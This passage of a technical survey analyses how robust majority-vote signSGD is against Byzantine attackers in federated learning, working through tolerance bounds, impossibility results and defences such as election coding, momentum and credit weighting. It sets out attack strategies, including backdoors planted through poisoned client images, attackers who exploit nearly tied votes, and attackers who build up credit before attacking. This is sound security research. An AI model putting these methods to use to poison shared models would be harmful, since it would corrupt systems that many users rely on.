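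Both conditions apply to each coordinate separately, so the number of attackers the theorem allows for the whole model is the lowest number it allows for any coordinate. In a large network, honest clients will probably be almost evenly split or mostly wrong on at least one coordinate. The number allowed for the whole model is then close to zero, even if attackers can win the vote on only a few coordinates.

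### An objection to the threat model

Jin and colleagues describe attackers by the average probability $q$ with which they send the wrong sign. If $H$ honest clients send the wrong sign with average probability $e$, the limit on the number of attackers approaches $(1-2e)H/(2q-1)$ as $H$ grows. At $e = 0.4$ and $q = 0.8$, this is about 33 attackers for every 100 honest clients, compared with 20 if the attackers always send the wrong sign. If attackers are as accurate as honest clients on average and reverse their own estimates, then $q = 1-e$ and the limit approaches one attacker per honest client, which matches the 50% limit for blind attackers.

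Mengoli and colleagues argue that this is not a Byzantine threat model. A Byzantine attacker can do anything, even when it knows what the defender expects, so a fixed probability cannot describe its behaviour. They also object that the model does not address cooperation between attackers, does not define the worst possible damage and relies on an unknown constant in the second condition.

The objection is fair when $q$ is below 1, because nothing forces an attacker to vote correctly a fifth of the time. It does not affect the limit $(1-2e)H$, which assumes that every attacker always votes against the true sign. Mengoli and colleagues themselves consider this the strongest attack. Their theorem does not cover clients with different data, because it assumes that all honest workers have unbiased estimates of one common gradient.

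### What the stochastic sign costs

Under the stochastic sign, the honest clients' average lead is the size of the sum of their gradients divided by $b$. The number of attackers the vote can tolerate is therefore at most

$$\frac{\big|\sum_m g_m\big|}{b},$$

where the sum covers the honest clients. In the three-client example this is 8/10 = 0.8, so the vote cannot tolerate even one attacker. If one joins, the vote is right 20% of the time, tied 50% of the time and wrong 30% of the time.

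The ordinary vote does no better here, since it was already wrong without an attacker. With 300 honest clients in the same proportions, the stochastic sign tolerates almost 80 attackers, or 21% of all clients, while the ordinary vote still fails without any attackers.

The stochastic sign makes the vote less robust in coordinates where honest clients agree. If the three gradients are +10, +1 and +1, the ordinary vote is 3 to 0 and withstands two attackers. With the stochastic sign and $b = 10$, the average lead is only 1.2 votes, which withstands one. The clients with small gradients lose most of their influence because they vote almost at random, while an attacker can vote the same way every time.

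Chen and colleagues had predicted a trade-off like this in 2019 from an informal argument about the median. Adding noise spreads out the honest values, so the same number of attackers can shift the median further.

A larger $b$ lowers the number of attackers tolerated in every coordinate. If 31 honest clients all have a gradient of 1 and $b$ is 10, the limit is 3.1 attackers. If their gradients shrink to 0.1, the limit falls to 0.31. Lowering $b$ as the gradients shrink would fix this, but would not help when the clients' gradients cancel. At the parameters that minimise the average loss, the gradients add up to zero even if each one is large, so the limit is zero for any $b$.

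An attacker that always opposes the true sign now joins the earlier three clients, whose losses are lowest at 0, 1 and 5. Here $x$ starts above 5, and ties leave it unchanged. The ordinary vote brings $x$ down to 5, then ties 2 to 2, and $x$ stops. The stochastic sign with $b = 4$ brings $x$ down to about 3.3, where the attacker cancels the honest clients' lead. Neither reaches the best value, 2, but the stochastic sign gets closer, even though it tolerates fewer attackers in coordinates where clients agree.

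### Handwritten digits divided by label

*Stochastic-Sign SGD for Federated Learning with Theoretical Guarantees* reports an experiment that measures both effects. 31 honest clients trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, each using all its images in every round. The attackers reversed the true gradient. The table gives the accuracy on test images when each client held images of two or four of the ten digits.

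| Rule and digits per client | No attackers | 1 attacker | 2 attackers | 3 attackers | 4 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vote, two digits | 70.03% | 66.31% | 60.19% | 56.23% | 47.44% |
| Ordinary vote, four digits | 90.53% | 88.21% | 87.34% | 82.49% | 81.51% |
| Stochastic sign, two digits | 92.34% | 93.14% | 92.71% | 91.13% | 84.49% |
| Stochastic sign, four digits | 93.12% | 93.38% | 93.39% | 92.19% | 92.31% |

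With two digits per client, the ordinary vote scores 22 points below the stochastic sign before any attacker joins, and four attackers, 11% of the 35 clients, lower its score by another 23 points. With four digits per client, the gap without attackers is less than 3 points, and four attackers lower the ordinary vote's score by 9. With one digit per client, the ordinary vote essentially fails even without attackers.

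These results make it more likely that uneven data contributed to the collapse of the signSGD baseline in Mozaffari and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment.

The two stochastic-sign rows show a best case because their $b$ in each coordinate is the largest gradient that any client had there, which real clients could not know. A real system would need to fix $b$ in advance or ask clients for the sizes of their gradients, and attackers could lie about those. In the same work, accuracy fell much faster as attackers joined when the fixed $b$ was larger. The table also stops at four attackers and covers one easy task, so it gives little evidence of when the stochastic sign fails.

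### What no rule can do

Some of the damage would occur under any aggregation rule, even if clients sent their full gradients. Suppose ten clients train a model with one parameter, $x$. Eight send the gradient $x$, as if their loss were $x^2/2$, and two send $x-5$, as if their loss were lowest at 5. The server knows that two of the ten are attackers.

If the two unusual clients are the attackers, the best value of $x$ for the eight honest clients is 0. But if the two unusual clients are honest and two of the other eight are attackers who copy their neighbours, then two honest clients have a minimum at 5 and six have a minimum at 0, so the best value is 1.25.

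The server receives the same messages in both cases, so it must choose the same $x$, and that $x$ is at least 0.625 away from the best value in one of them. Remembering past rounds can help when honest clients differ only by noise, but it does not help here because each client sends the same gradients in both cases in every round. More data and larger batches do not help either, since there is no noise to reduce.

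Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proved a general version of this limit in a later paper on bucketing, a method that averages the updates of random groups of clients before applying a robust rule. If $G^2$ bounds the variance across honest clients' gradients, each computed on all of that client's data, then no rule can guarantee a squared gradient norm smaller than order $\alpha G^2$. *Fixing by Mixing* restates this result.

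Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, point out that such a bound may not exist even for simple problems. In one of their examples, two clients fit a straight line through the origin and each has a single data point. One client's gradient equals the parameter, and the other's is always zero, so the variance grows without limit as the parameter does. They therefore let the variance grow with the true gradient $g$:

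$$\frac1H\sum_{m}\lVert g_m - g\rVert^2 \;\le\; G^2 + \rho^2\lVert g\rVert^2.$$

The number ρ measures how quickly the disagreement grows. Under this condition, no rule can give a useful guarantee once the attackers' share reaches $1/(2+\rho^2)$. That is one half if ρ is 0, one third if ρ is 1 and one sixth if ρ is 2. For smaller shares, there are still strongly convex problems on which any rule leaves the loss above its minimum by at least

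$$\frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{\alpha\,G^2}{1-(2+\rho^2)\,\alpha},$$

where μ again measures how sharply the loss curves upward.

The proof extends the ten-client argument by making the middle clients' losses nearly flat, so that these clients have little effect on where the average loss is lowest. Once attackers reach the critical share, the best parameters in the two indistinguishable cases can be arbitrarily far apart.

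These impossibility results describe the worst case. Allouah and colleagues also trained a linear regression model with seven honest clients, each holding a single data point, and three attackers. A robust form of gradient descent still succeeded against the four attacks they tried.

The lower bounds fall to zero as the attackers' share α falls to zero, because without attackers the server can take the mean. The vote can be wrong even without attackers, and that part of its error comes from its design. *Fixing by Mixing* makes a similar criticism of the coordinate-wise median, whose error factor stays at a constant level as the attackers' share shrinks, while the best possible factor shrinks to zero.

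Sending full gradients instead of signs does not fully solve the problem. *Byzantine-Resilient SGD in High Dimensions on Heterogeneous Data* (Data and Diggavi, 2020) analyses a server that receives full gradients and filters out outliers. This method tolerates attackers up to a quarter of all workers, without assuming anything about the shape of the noise. Larger batches reduce the error caused by noise, but an error of the order of the squared difference between clients' gradients remains.

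### Honest minorities

An honest client with unusual data can send exactly the same votes as an attacker. The majority rule that protects against attackers therefore also overrides honest clients in the minority.

Suppose 30 of 100 honest clients use a dialect that the model handles badly. For one parameter that matters for this dialect, each of these 30 clients has a gradient of +5, and each of the other 70 has a gradient of −0.1. The mean is +1.43, so lowering the parameter would reduce the average loss. But the vote is 70 to 30 for the negative sign, so the server raises the parameter, which helps the 70 slightly and hurts the 30 a lot. The update would be the same if the 30 had a gradient of +500. If their gradient were only +0.1, the mean would also be negative and overriding them would be reasonable, but the server receives only signs, so it cannot distinguish these cases.

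If the same clients take part in every round, the parameter keeps moving against the minority's votes until enough of the majority change theirs, which depends only on the majority's data.

Disagreement among honest clients also narrows the honest margin, so fewer attackers are needed to reverse the vote. In the dialect example, 41 attackers can do this by joining the minority. By picking whichever side is losing in each coordinate, attackers can look like clients with slightly unusual data.

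Some defences further reduce the influence of honest clients in the minority. For example, *Stochastic-Sign SGD for Federated Learning with Theoretical Guarantees* proposes a weighted vote that gives less weight to clients that often disagree with the majority, which may include honest clients with unusual data.

The stochastic sign does let the minority change the outcome. With $b = 5$, the 30 dialect users always vote plus and the other 70 vote minus only 51% of the time, so plus leads by 28.6 votes on average. But without the dialect users, the other 70 give minus an average lead of only 1.4 votes, so two attackers who claim a gradient of +5 are enough to outvote them on average. Under the ordinary vote, it would take 71 attackers.

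## Harms that a convergence guarantee does not cover

The convergence theorems for majority voting give an upper bound on the size of the gradient of the loss $f$, averaged over all rounds. Training can satisfy this bound and still produce a poor model, or one that works well on ordinary data but has a hidden fault. The theorems also take as given the attackers' share of the workers in each round, and a server that samples a few phones at a time has little control over that share.

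### Small gradients at bad models

Neural networks have many stationary points, some with much higher loss than others. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that powerful attackers may steer training to a bad one. They settle for convergence to stationary points "without placing guarantees on their quality". They also do not address saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some directions.

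Suppose a model has one parameter $x$, and its loss has the gradient $x(x-2)(x+0.5)$. The loss has a good minimum at $x=2$, where it equals −2, and a bad one at $x=-0.5$, where it is about −0.05. A local maximum at $x=0$ separates them. Training starts at $x=0.2$, on the good side, with noise of standard deviation 1 and a very large number of workers. If 20% of the workers know the true gradient and always vote against its sign, they win the vote wherever the gradient's magnitude is below 0.32. At the starting point the magnitude is 0.25, so they can push $x$ past 0. They can then vote honestly for the rest of the run, because the honest workers will take $x$ to the bad minimum.

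Judged by the size of the gradient, as in the theorems, the attacked run looks better than an honest one. The gradient never exceeds 0.25 on the way to the bad minimum but reaches 1.6 on the way to the good one. Larger batches make it harder for attackers to push the run across the ridge, but the gradient is zero at the top of the ridge whatever the batch size, so they can still succeed from some starting points.

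The average gradient size also does not show when the gradient was large. If the size is 0.1 for 9,900 rounds and 10 for the last 100, the average is only about 0.2, but people use the model from the last round. Attackers therefore lose little by behaving well until late in training, when the vote is easier to win because sign accuracy has fallen.

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018) argued in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* that convergence is not enough, because defences proven to converge still leave attackers some leeway in high dimensions. They built an attack that exploits this leeway and found it highly effective on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They also proposed Bulyan, the combination of Krum and trimming described earlier, and proved that it reduces the leeway to order $1/\sqrt d$.

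A large $d$ helps attackers when an aggregation rule relies on the overall distance between messages. If honest gradients have noise with standard deviation 1 in each of 1.66 million coordinates, two of them typically lie about 1,800 apart. A message can then be wrong by hundreds of standard deviations in a single coordinate without standing out. The vote blocks this attack, but not one that spreads small errors over many coordinates. Baruch and colleagues found that such an attack can plant a backdoor as well as disrupt convergence when used against other rules. According to Mengoli and colleagues, nobody has yet determined how much robustness signSGD loses in very large models.

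### Backdoors and nearly tied votes

A backdoor often depends on a trigger, such as a small logo in the corner of a picture, that makes the model give the answer the attacker chose. Honest clients have no pictures with the trigger, so the loss $f$ does not depend on the model's output for such pictures. Two models can therefore have the same loss and gradient even if only one has a backdoor.

A client can plant a backdoor by adding a trigger to some of its own images, giving them the wrong label and then training as usual. It does not need to know the true gradient or the other clients' votes. Its votes are the signs of an accurate gradient for the poisoned data, so the client falls outside the class of blind attackers, who start from an honest estimate.

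Some parameters affect how the model responds to the trigger but hardly affect how it classifies ordinary pictures. The honest gradient for these parameters is close to zero, so honest clients vote almost at random. With 100 such clients, one side typically leads by about 10 votes. By the honest-margin rule, 10 attackers who vote together will usually decide the result. They win 82% of the time, tie 5% and lose 14%.

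When honest clients vote randomly, the winning side's typical lead grows only with the square root of their number. Attackers can match that lead with about 32 votes against 1,000 honest clients, or 100 against 10,000, which is about 1% of the total. Adding honest clients raises the number of attackers needed but lowers the share. The random votes also cancel over many rounds, while the attackers' votes all push in the same direction. Attackers need more votes the more consistently honest clients vote one way.

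Giving each client one vote has a similar weakness in methods like Federated Rank Learning. Some of the ranked connections are easier to attack than others, as the title of *Not All Edges are Equally Robust* (2025) indicates.

### Tests of the vote against backdoors

Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel (2020) tested the plain vote in *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate*. Clients, 10% of them corrupt, trained a network with about 1.2 million parameters. Each corrupt client added a small plus sign to half of its pictures from one class and relabelled those pictures as another class.

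In the first test, clients held random samples of clothing pictures, and the attackers wanted the model to classify sandals marked with a plus sign as sneakers. In the second, 3,383 users held their own handwritten digits, the server sampled 1% of users per round, and the attackers wanted the model to classify marked 1s as 7s. The table shows how often the backdoor worked and how accurate the model was on ordinary pictures.

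| Rule | Clothing: backdoor | Clothing: accuracy | Digits: backdoor | Digits: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 100% | 93.4% | 99.3% | 98.5% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 100% | 92.8% | 82.3% | 96.3% |
| Vote | 100% | 92.9% | 99.8% | 97.6% |

The majority vote gave no protection in either test. In the clothing test, the model trained with it had an accuracy on ordinary pictures within one percentage point of the 93.5% that averaging reached without an attack, so a server that checked only this accuracy would probably not have detected the attack.

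Counting votes shows this is plausible. Each round of the digit test had about 34 clients, about 3 of them corrupt. If the other 31 vote at random on some parameter, three attackers win 64% of the time and lose 24%. At the learning rate of 0.001 that the test used for the vote, that parameter moves about 0.2 in the attackers' direction over 500 rounds, roughly ten times as far as it typically would by chance alone.

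The evidence is still thin. It comes from one paper, which used small images and a method that was not quite signSGD, since clients trained locally before the server took the signs of their total changes. The result also depends on the trigger. Ozdayi and colleagues report that the vote did well against several other triggers in further tests on the digits, at least in its best configurations, which could include clipping, added noise and their own defence. With the plus-sign trigger, even the best configuration left the backdoor working 92.1% of the time on clothing and 54.2% on digits.

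Mozaffari and colleagues tested signSGD only against untargeted attacks, which try to lower accuracy on all inputs. They consider these attacks more severe than targeted ones because they affect most clients. But measuring accuracy on clean data reveals an untargeted attack, not a backdoor.

### Reversing the step where clients disagree

The defence that Ozdayi and colleagues propose, the robust learning rate, uses the signs as a test of agreement. Let $\Delta_{m,i}$ be the change that client $m$ wants in parameter $i$, and let θ be a threshold. The server uses the learning rate

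$$\eta_i = \begin{cases} \eta & \text{if } \big|\sum_m \operatorname{sign}(\Delta_{m,i})\big| \ge \theta,\\ -\eta & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and multiplies it by the ordinary average of the changes. Where the winning side leads by fewer than θ votes, the parameter moves away from the average. The variant that Bernstein and colleagues had sketched would only leave such a parameter where it was. The idea is that attackers and honest clients pull in different directions on the parameters that carry the backdoor, so a reversed step there undoes the attackers' work.

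On the clothing pictures, averaging with this rule reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 0% and lowered accuracy by half a point. On the digits, the backdoor's success rate also fell to 0% in one set of runs, but accuracy fell from 98.5% to 95.2%. The accuracy loss grows with the number of attackers the server prepares for. In tests on the clothing pictures with 40 clients, the backdoor's success rate stayed at 0%, but accuracy fell to 89.6% when 20% of clients were corrupt and to 82.5% when 40% were. Accuracy with plain averaging stayed near 93%.

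The results are also sensitive to the threshold θ. In one digit experiment, the server switched the defence on late in training to remove an existing backdoor. With θ = 7, the backdoor's success rate fell from 99% to 2% and then climbed back to 45%. With θ = 8, the success rate ended at 1.4%, but accuracy fell from above 97% to 93.4%.

The rule also gives untargeted attackers a new way to reverse the step. With 8 attackers, 32 honest clients and θ = 12 (the values in the 20% test), they can do this wherever the honest clients' lead is below 20 votes, because voting against the honest majority brings the total below 12. Under the plain vote, the same attackers can reverse the step only where the lead is below 8.

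The 40% test had 16 attackers and θ = 20. If the attackers all voted against the honest clients, even unanimous honest clients would lead by only 24 − 16 = 8 votes, which is below θ, so the server would step in the wrong direction on every parameter. The attackers in the test had no reason to try this, since they wanted the model to keep working on ordinary pictures.

Ozdayi and colleagues suggest that θ can lie anywhere from $B+1$ to $M-B$. The lower limit prevents $B$ attackers from reaching the threshold alone. But unanimous honest clients can prevail over the attackers only if θ is at most $M-2B$. Both conditions can hold only if fewer than a third of the clients are attackers. Ozdayi and colleagues also tested attackers who reverse their training objective, and with clipping the model kept 90.8% accuracy on clothing and 92.2% on digits. These results are reassuring for thresholds chosen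 for few attackers, but not for those in the 40% test.

### Which clients take part in a round

Because the server samples only some of the clients, the attackers' share α of the voters changes from round to round. If 20% of the population is malicious and the server samples 11 clients, attackers hold a majority in about 1.2% of rounds. In those rounds they decide the sign of every coordinate, even if all the honest clients agree.

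The next table gives the percentage of rounds in which this happens, assuming uniform sampling from a very large population.

| Clients sampled | 20% malicious | 30% malicious | 40% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.2% | 7.8% | 24.7% |
| 25 | 0.04% | 1.7% | 15.4% |
| 101 | under 0.001% | 0.001% | 2.1% |

Majority vote limits the damage better than the median does when attackers hold a majority in some rounds. Such attackers can set the median to any value and wreck the model in one round. Under majority vote, 12 of these rounds at a learning rate of η = 0.0001 move a parameter by at most 0.0012, and later rounds with honest majorities can undo much of that.

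SignSGD collapsed in Mozaffari and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test with 20% malicious clients. Occasional attacker majorities cannot explain this either. The test sampled 25 of 1,000 clients in each of 2,000 rounds, so on average attackers should have had a majority in less than one round of the whole run. They must have won mostly by exploiting disagreement among honest clients. The damage depended on the task. With the same share of attackers, signSGD's accuracy fell from 97.2% to 96.2% on MNIST and from 79.3% to 55.1% on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits divided by writer.

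Sampling more clients makes attacker majorities rare but does not protect coordinates on which honest clients are almost evenly split. If 20% of clients are attackers, a round of 25 has about 5 attackers, roughly the typical lead when 20 honest clients vote at random. A round of 1,000 has about 200 attackers, while the typical lead among 800 honest clients is about 28, so the attackers would decide nearly every such coordinate.

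Some phones are available more often than others, so real sampling is not uniform. If attackers' devices make up 20% of the population but are available three times as often as honest ones, they make up 43% of the available clients. With 11 clients per round, attackers would then have a majority in 31% of rounds.

### Fake clients and miscounted attackers

Attackers can also raise their share by registering fake clients, known as Sybils. One Sybil for every four honest clients is enough to reach 20%. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) notes that emulators and virtual machines make fake clients fairly cheap to run, although a server that verifies devices may catch them.

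FoolsGold, a defence designed for Sybil attacks, gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble each other, because Sybils with a shared goal tend to send similar updates. But honest clients with similar data also send similar updates. In tests by Ozdayi and colleagues, the backdoor still worked against FoolsGold 100% of the time on clothing and 98.5% of the time on digits.

Many defences also need an estimate of the number of attackers. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) studies what happens when that estimate is wrong. Let $\hat B$ be the number of attackers a rule is set to withstand and $B$ the true number. If $\hat B < B$, the error can be arbitrarily large. For example, a trimmed mean that removes five values from each end has no protection against a sixth extreme value on one side.

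If $\hat B$ is high enough, they prove that the squared error of the best such rule, relative to the variance among honest clients, is in the worst case of order

$$\frac{\hat B}{M-B-\hat B}.$$

With 100 clients and 10 attackers, this is 0.125 if the server is configured for 10 attackers and 0.8 if it is configured for 40, more than six times as much. Sampling clients makes the right number harder to choose. If the server draws 25 clients from a population with 20% attackers, it gets 5 attackers on average but more than 5 in 38% of rounds.

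Neither the coordinate-wise median nor the vote requires this choice, since neither has a setting for the number of attackers. But the median loses accuracy in exchange for its protection whether or not there are attackers. With 101 clients and no attackers, its relative squared error can be as high as 0.98, the same as for a trimmed mean that removes 50 values from each end. The vote is the sign of that median, so it shares this loss.

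Someone running the vote still has to estimate α to choose a batch size and decide how many clients to sample.

### Attackers who do not communicate

Attacks on robust rules often assume that the attackers coordinate. Mouri and colleagues argue that this is unrealistic at scale, since controlling 20% of a million clients would mean keeping 200,000 devices in contact with each other. In their attack, XFED, each compromised client uses only its own data and the models it has received from the server, and does not know which rule the server uses.

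The closest rule to the majority vote in the experiments was the coordinate-wise median; the majority vote itself was not tested. With 20% malicious clients, the stronger of two versions of the attack lowered the median's accuracy by 12 to 71 percentage points across eight test set-ups. On CIFAR-10 the drop was 26 points. SignGuard, a filter that uses gradient signs to identify suspicious updates, lost 28 points on CIFAR-10 and 81 on MNIST.

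These numbers do not apply directly to the majority vote. XFED depends on choosing how far to move an update without making it an outlier, and the vote discards that distance. If each attacker reversed the signs of its own noisy estimate, it would be a blind attacker, and with data from a common pool the theorem for blind attackers would apply.

Attackers can vote alike without exchanging messages. All clients receive the same model from the server, and malware can give every infected phone the same rule for turning that model into votes. The infected phones would then cast identical votes, without the accidental disagreement that weakens blind attackers, and would act as a bloc in every coordinate where the vote is nearly tied.

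## Ways to strengthen the vote, and their costs

Most repairs to the vote either widen the honest workers' lead in each coordinate or give suspected attackers less weight. Larger batches widen this lead by reducing noise, and the stochastic sign can widen it when clients hold different data. Other repairs share data among workers, average gradients over many rounds, or keep a record of how each worker has voted. Some newer methods replace the vote with another robust rule and compress less.

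### Giving the same data to several workers

In the scheme from *Election Coding for Distributed Learning*, several workers process the same data. The server splits the training data into as many partitions as there are workers and gives each worker several of them. For each coordinate, a worker computes the gradient's sign on each of its partitions and sends the majority sign. The server then takes the majority of the workers' messages, which are still one bit per coordinate.

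The aim is perfect tolerance, meaning that the server ends up with the sign most partitions support, whatever $B$ attackers send. The hardest case is the closest vote, which leaves $(M-1)/2$ partitions on the losing side if $M$ is odd. The paper proves that tolerance is perfect exactly when, for every possible choice of those partitions, at most $(M-1)/2 - B$ workers have a local majority on the losing side. Even with $B$ attackers added, the losing side is then at least one vote short of a majority.

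With five workers and one attacker, the vote is correct as long as at most one worker has a wrong local majority. The paper's construction assigns partition 1 to worker 1, partitions 2, 3 and 4 to worker 2, and all five partitions to each of workers 3, 4 and 5. If two partitions have the minority sign, workers 3 to 5 still have the right local majority. Worker 1 is wrong only if partition 1 is one of the two, and worker 2 is wrong only if both are among its three, so they cannot both be wrong. The workers process $1+3+15=19$ partitions in total, or 3.8 each on average.

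In general, the average number of partitions per worker is

$$r = \frac{M+2B+1}{2} - \left(\left\lfloor\frac{M-2B-1}{2(B+1)}\right\rfloor+\frac12\right)\frac{M-2B-1}{M}.$$

This is 6.8 for nine workers with two attackers, and about 70 for 101 workers with 20. In the larger system, 69 of the workers process every partition, so the code removes the speed advantage of distributed training, and a round takes as long as it would on one machine doing all the work.

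A simpler scheme achieves the same protection with less computation. The server can pick $2B+1$ workers, have each of them process all the data, and ignore the rest. At most $B$ of them are attackers, so the majority message is always correct. Averaged over all $M$ workers, the load is $2B+1$, which is below $r$ whenever $M$ is larger than $2B+1$. With five workers and one attacker, the load is 3 instead of 3.8. DRACO, an earlier coding scheme for full-precision gradients, also has a load of $2B+1$.

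Sharing data improves the vote more than larger batches do. With the same five workers, a sign accuracy $p$ of 0.58 on each partition, Gaussian noise and one attacker who knows the true sign, the plain vote is right 44% of the time. The code raises this to 65%, the same as a plain vote without an attacker. If the honest workers instead use the same extra computation for batches 3.8 times larger, the vote is right 57% of the time. Honest workers who process the same data make the same mistakes, so they do not cancel each other's votes.

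#### Cheaper random codes

The paper also proposes random codes, in which each worker takes each partition with a fixed probability. These codes give no perfect guarantee but allow much smaller loads. The paper proves that, as the number of workers grows, the chance of a wrong result goes to zero for any minority of attackers if each worker takes on the order of $\sqrt{M\log M}$ partitions. For the small codes in the experiments, the bound on a worker's own error is above 1, so only the experiments support their use.

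Those experiments trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The table gives the minutes needed to reach each of three levels of test accuracy when three of the nine workers were attackers.

| Partitions per worker | 60% | 79% | 88% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain vote) | 167 | 750 | never |
| 2 on average | 60 | 352 | 609 |
| 3 on average | 26 | 123 | 394 |

Processing two partitions doubles the work per round, yet training reaches 88% sooner than the plain vote reaches 79%. The advantage is much smaller with fewer attackers. With two attackers among nine workers, the plain vote took 382 minutes to reach 89%, while the random code with two partitions per worker took 334.

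In a further test, workers processed 2.5 or 3 partitions each but with batches half the size, so each did only 1.25 or 1.5 times as much work as in the plain vote. The random codes still led by 20 to 30% in accuracy. All runs, including those of the plain vote, used momentum of 0.9. The attackers reversed their own messages, a weaker attack than opposing the true gradient.

#### Limits of the guarantee

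Perfect tolerance restores the honest majority's vote, which can still be wrong. In the five-worker example, the code is wrong 35% of the time because noise gives most of the partitions the wrong sign. Perfect tolerance also doesn't solve the problem of partitions having different data. If three partitions have gradients of +10, −1 and −1, the code returns a negative sign even though the mean gradient is positive.

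The paper assumes that workers are trustworthy and that attackers corrupt only the links between them and the server, which is a narrower threat model than the word "Byzantine" suggests. This assumption matters little if the server hands out the data, since a dishonest worker, like a corrupted link, can send only +1 or −1. It matters a great deal when clients supply the data, because a client could mislabel its images before sharing them. Honest workers would then compute correctly on the mislabelled data and send the resulting votes.

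More fundamentally, the method can't be used in federated learning, because sharing partitions would mean sending one person's data to other people's phones, which federated learning is meant to avoid.

### Averaging over many rounds

Momentum makes honest votes more accurate without sharing data. If the true gradient changes slowly, the signal in Signum's running average stays about the same size while the noise partly cancels. The standard deviation of the noise shrinks by a factor of

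$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\beta}{1+\beta}},$$

which is about 1/4.4 for β = 0.9 and 1/14 for β = 0.99. Against colluding attackers who know the true gradient, the earlier rise in sign accuracy from 0.58 to 0.81 at β = 0.9 lifts the share that the vote tolerates on average from just under 14% to 38%.

Momentum also lowers the error floor these attackers can enforce. In the earlier example with the loss $x^2/2$ and 20% attackers, training got stuck at $x = 0.32$. With β = 0.9 the sticking point is about 0.07, and with β = 0.99 about 0.02. It reaches zero only if β moves towards 1 during training. The workers have to average their gradients before the vote. Averaging the results of past votes on the server instead would not help in this example, since the attackers win every vote below 0.32.

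The drawback of averaging gradients over rounds is that each worker's vote depends partly on earlier versions of the model. The gradients in the average have a mean age of 9 rounds with β = 0.9 and 99 rounds with β = 0.99.

#### Whether the lower bound applies to the vote

Karimireddy and colleagues proved a lower bound for methods without memory. It applies to the vote without momentum, but only when gradient noise stays at a fixed level. The published convergence theorems for the vote avoid the bound by using batches that grow with the length of training, which reduces the noise.

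The bound does not apply to Signum because each worker's vote depends on its own past gradients, but this does not prove that Signum converges against colluding attackers. Karimireddy and colleagues' convergence proof combines momentum with a rule whose output stays close to the mean of the honest messages. The majority vote does not meet that condition, because it outputs only +1 or −1 however small the mean is.

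#### Where momentum does not help

Momentum reduces the noise in each client's gradient but not the differences between clients, and it can make those differences more harmful, as larger batches do. In the earlier example, three clients had gradients of +10, −1 and −1 with noise of standard deviation 10, and the vote was right 63% of the time. With β = 0.9 it is right 55% of the time, and with β = 0.99 only 15%, because the two clients with negative gradients vote for the wrong sign more consistently.

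Averaging gradients does not protect the parameters that carry a backdoor if the honest workers' expected gradient for them is zero, because an average of pure noise is still positive half the time.

On phones, the running average can also be out of date. If the server samples 1% of clients in each round, a phone takes part about once in 100 rounds. With β = 0.9, the gradients in its running average are then 900 rounds old on average. At a learning rate of 0.0001, a parameter can move by up to 0.09 in that time.

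### Weighting votes by past behaviour

A server that recognises workers from one round to the next can give less weight to those that often vote against the result. *Stochastic-Sign SGD for Federated Learning with Theoretical Guarantees* describes such a scheme. Every worker $m$ starts with a credit $c_m$ of 1. In each round:

1. The server multiplies each worker's votes by its credit, or by zero if the credit is negative, and takes the sign of the total in each coordinate.
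2. It compares each worker's votes with the result.
3. It adds to the worker's credit the share of coordinates where the two agree, minus the share where they differ.

A worker that agrees with the result on 60% of coordinates therefore gains 0.2 credits per round. Suppose the result is right on 80% of coordinates and an attacker always votes against the true sign. The attacker then agrees with the result on only 20% of coordinates, loses 0.6 credits per round and has no vote left by the third round.

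The scheme relies on the early results being mostly right. The paper argues that the server can identify the attackers at the start of training, when honest workers are most accurate. By the time gradients become small and the plain vote would fail, the attackers should have little weight.

The paper's experiments ran the scheme with the stochastic sign and 31 honest clients, each holding images of a single class. On MNIST, accuracy with up to 3 attackers was comparable to accuracy with none. On CIFAR-10 with 5 attackers, unweighted training diverged, while weighted training did almost as well as it did without an attack. The weighted vote did better with 10 attackers than the unweighted vote did with one. These gains are large, but the attackers reversed their signs, which is the behaviour the credits detect best.

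#### Attackers who behave well at first

An attacker who knows the rule can earn credit before attacking. Suppose 31 honest clients agree with the result of the vote on 55% of coordinates, because their data differ and the stochastic sign adds randomness. Each gains 0.1 credit per round. Seven attackers with more representative data vote honestly at first, agree on 75% of coordinates and gain 0.5 each per round. After 61 rounds, the seven attackers have more credit than the 31 honest clients combined.

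Once the attackers can decide every coordinate, each of them gains a full credit per round because the result always matches their vote, while honest clients lose credit for disagreeing. Under the plain vote, seven attackers could never outvote 31 honest clients who agreed. The attackers' advantage in this example is realistic, because in the CIFAR-10 test each attacker held 2,000 images drawn at random from the training set, which are a better guide to the overall gradient than images of one class.

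Letting old credit fade does not fix this. If the server multiplied every credit by 0.99 each round, honest clients would settle at a credit of about 10 and the well-behaved attackers at about 50, so seven attackers could still outvote 31 honest clients. Fading helps once attackers start losing votes, because their credit then falls faster.

Attackers can also vote falsely on only a few parameters. The credit counts all parameters equally, so voting falsely on 1% of them lowers an attacker's credit by at most 0.02 per round, which is little for an attacker who gains 0.5 per round. In a model with 1.66 million parameters, 1% is 16,600 parameters, which might be enough for a backdoor.

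#### Counting bad votes in reverse

Park and Lee (2024), in *SignSGD with Federated Defense*, go further and make use of the attackers' votes. The server estimates how often each worker has voted against the result. If $e$ is that share, the worker's vote gets the weight

$$\ln\frac{1-e}{e}.$$

This is the best possible weighting if workers err independently and $e$ is each worker's true error rate. A worker that is wrong 42% of the time gets a weight of about 0.32, while one that is wrong 58% of the time gets about −0.32, so the server counts its vote in reverse. A blind attacker that reverses its own estimate is then as useful as an honest worker. In the earlier example with seven workers, three such attackers lowered the accuracy of the vote from 67% to 52.5%, and the correct weights would restore it to 67%.

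This explains Park and Lee's claim that the convergence rate does not depend on the number of attackers, as long as they are a minority. The attackers they consider flip each sign with a fixed probability and cannot see honest workers' data. Under such attacks, they report that their method is much more accurate than the plain vote on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. An attacker who knew the true sign and always voted against it would be even easier to handle, because its reversed vote would always be right.

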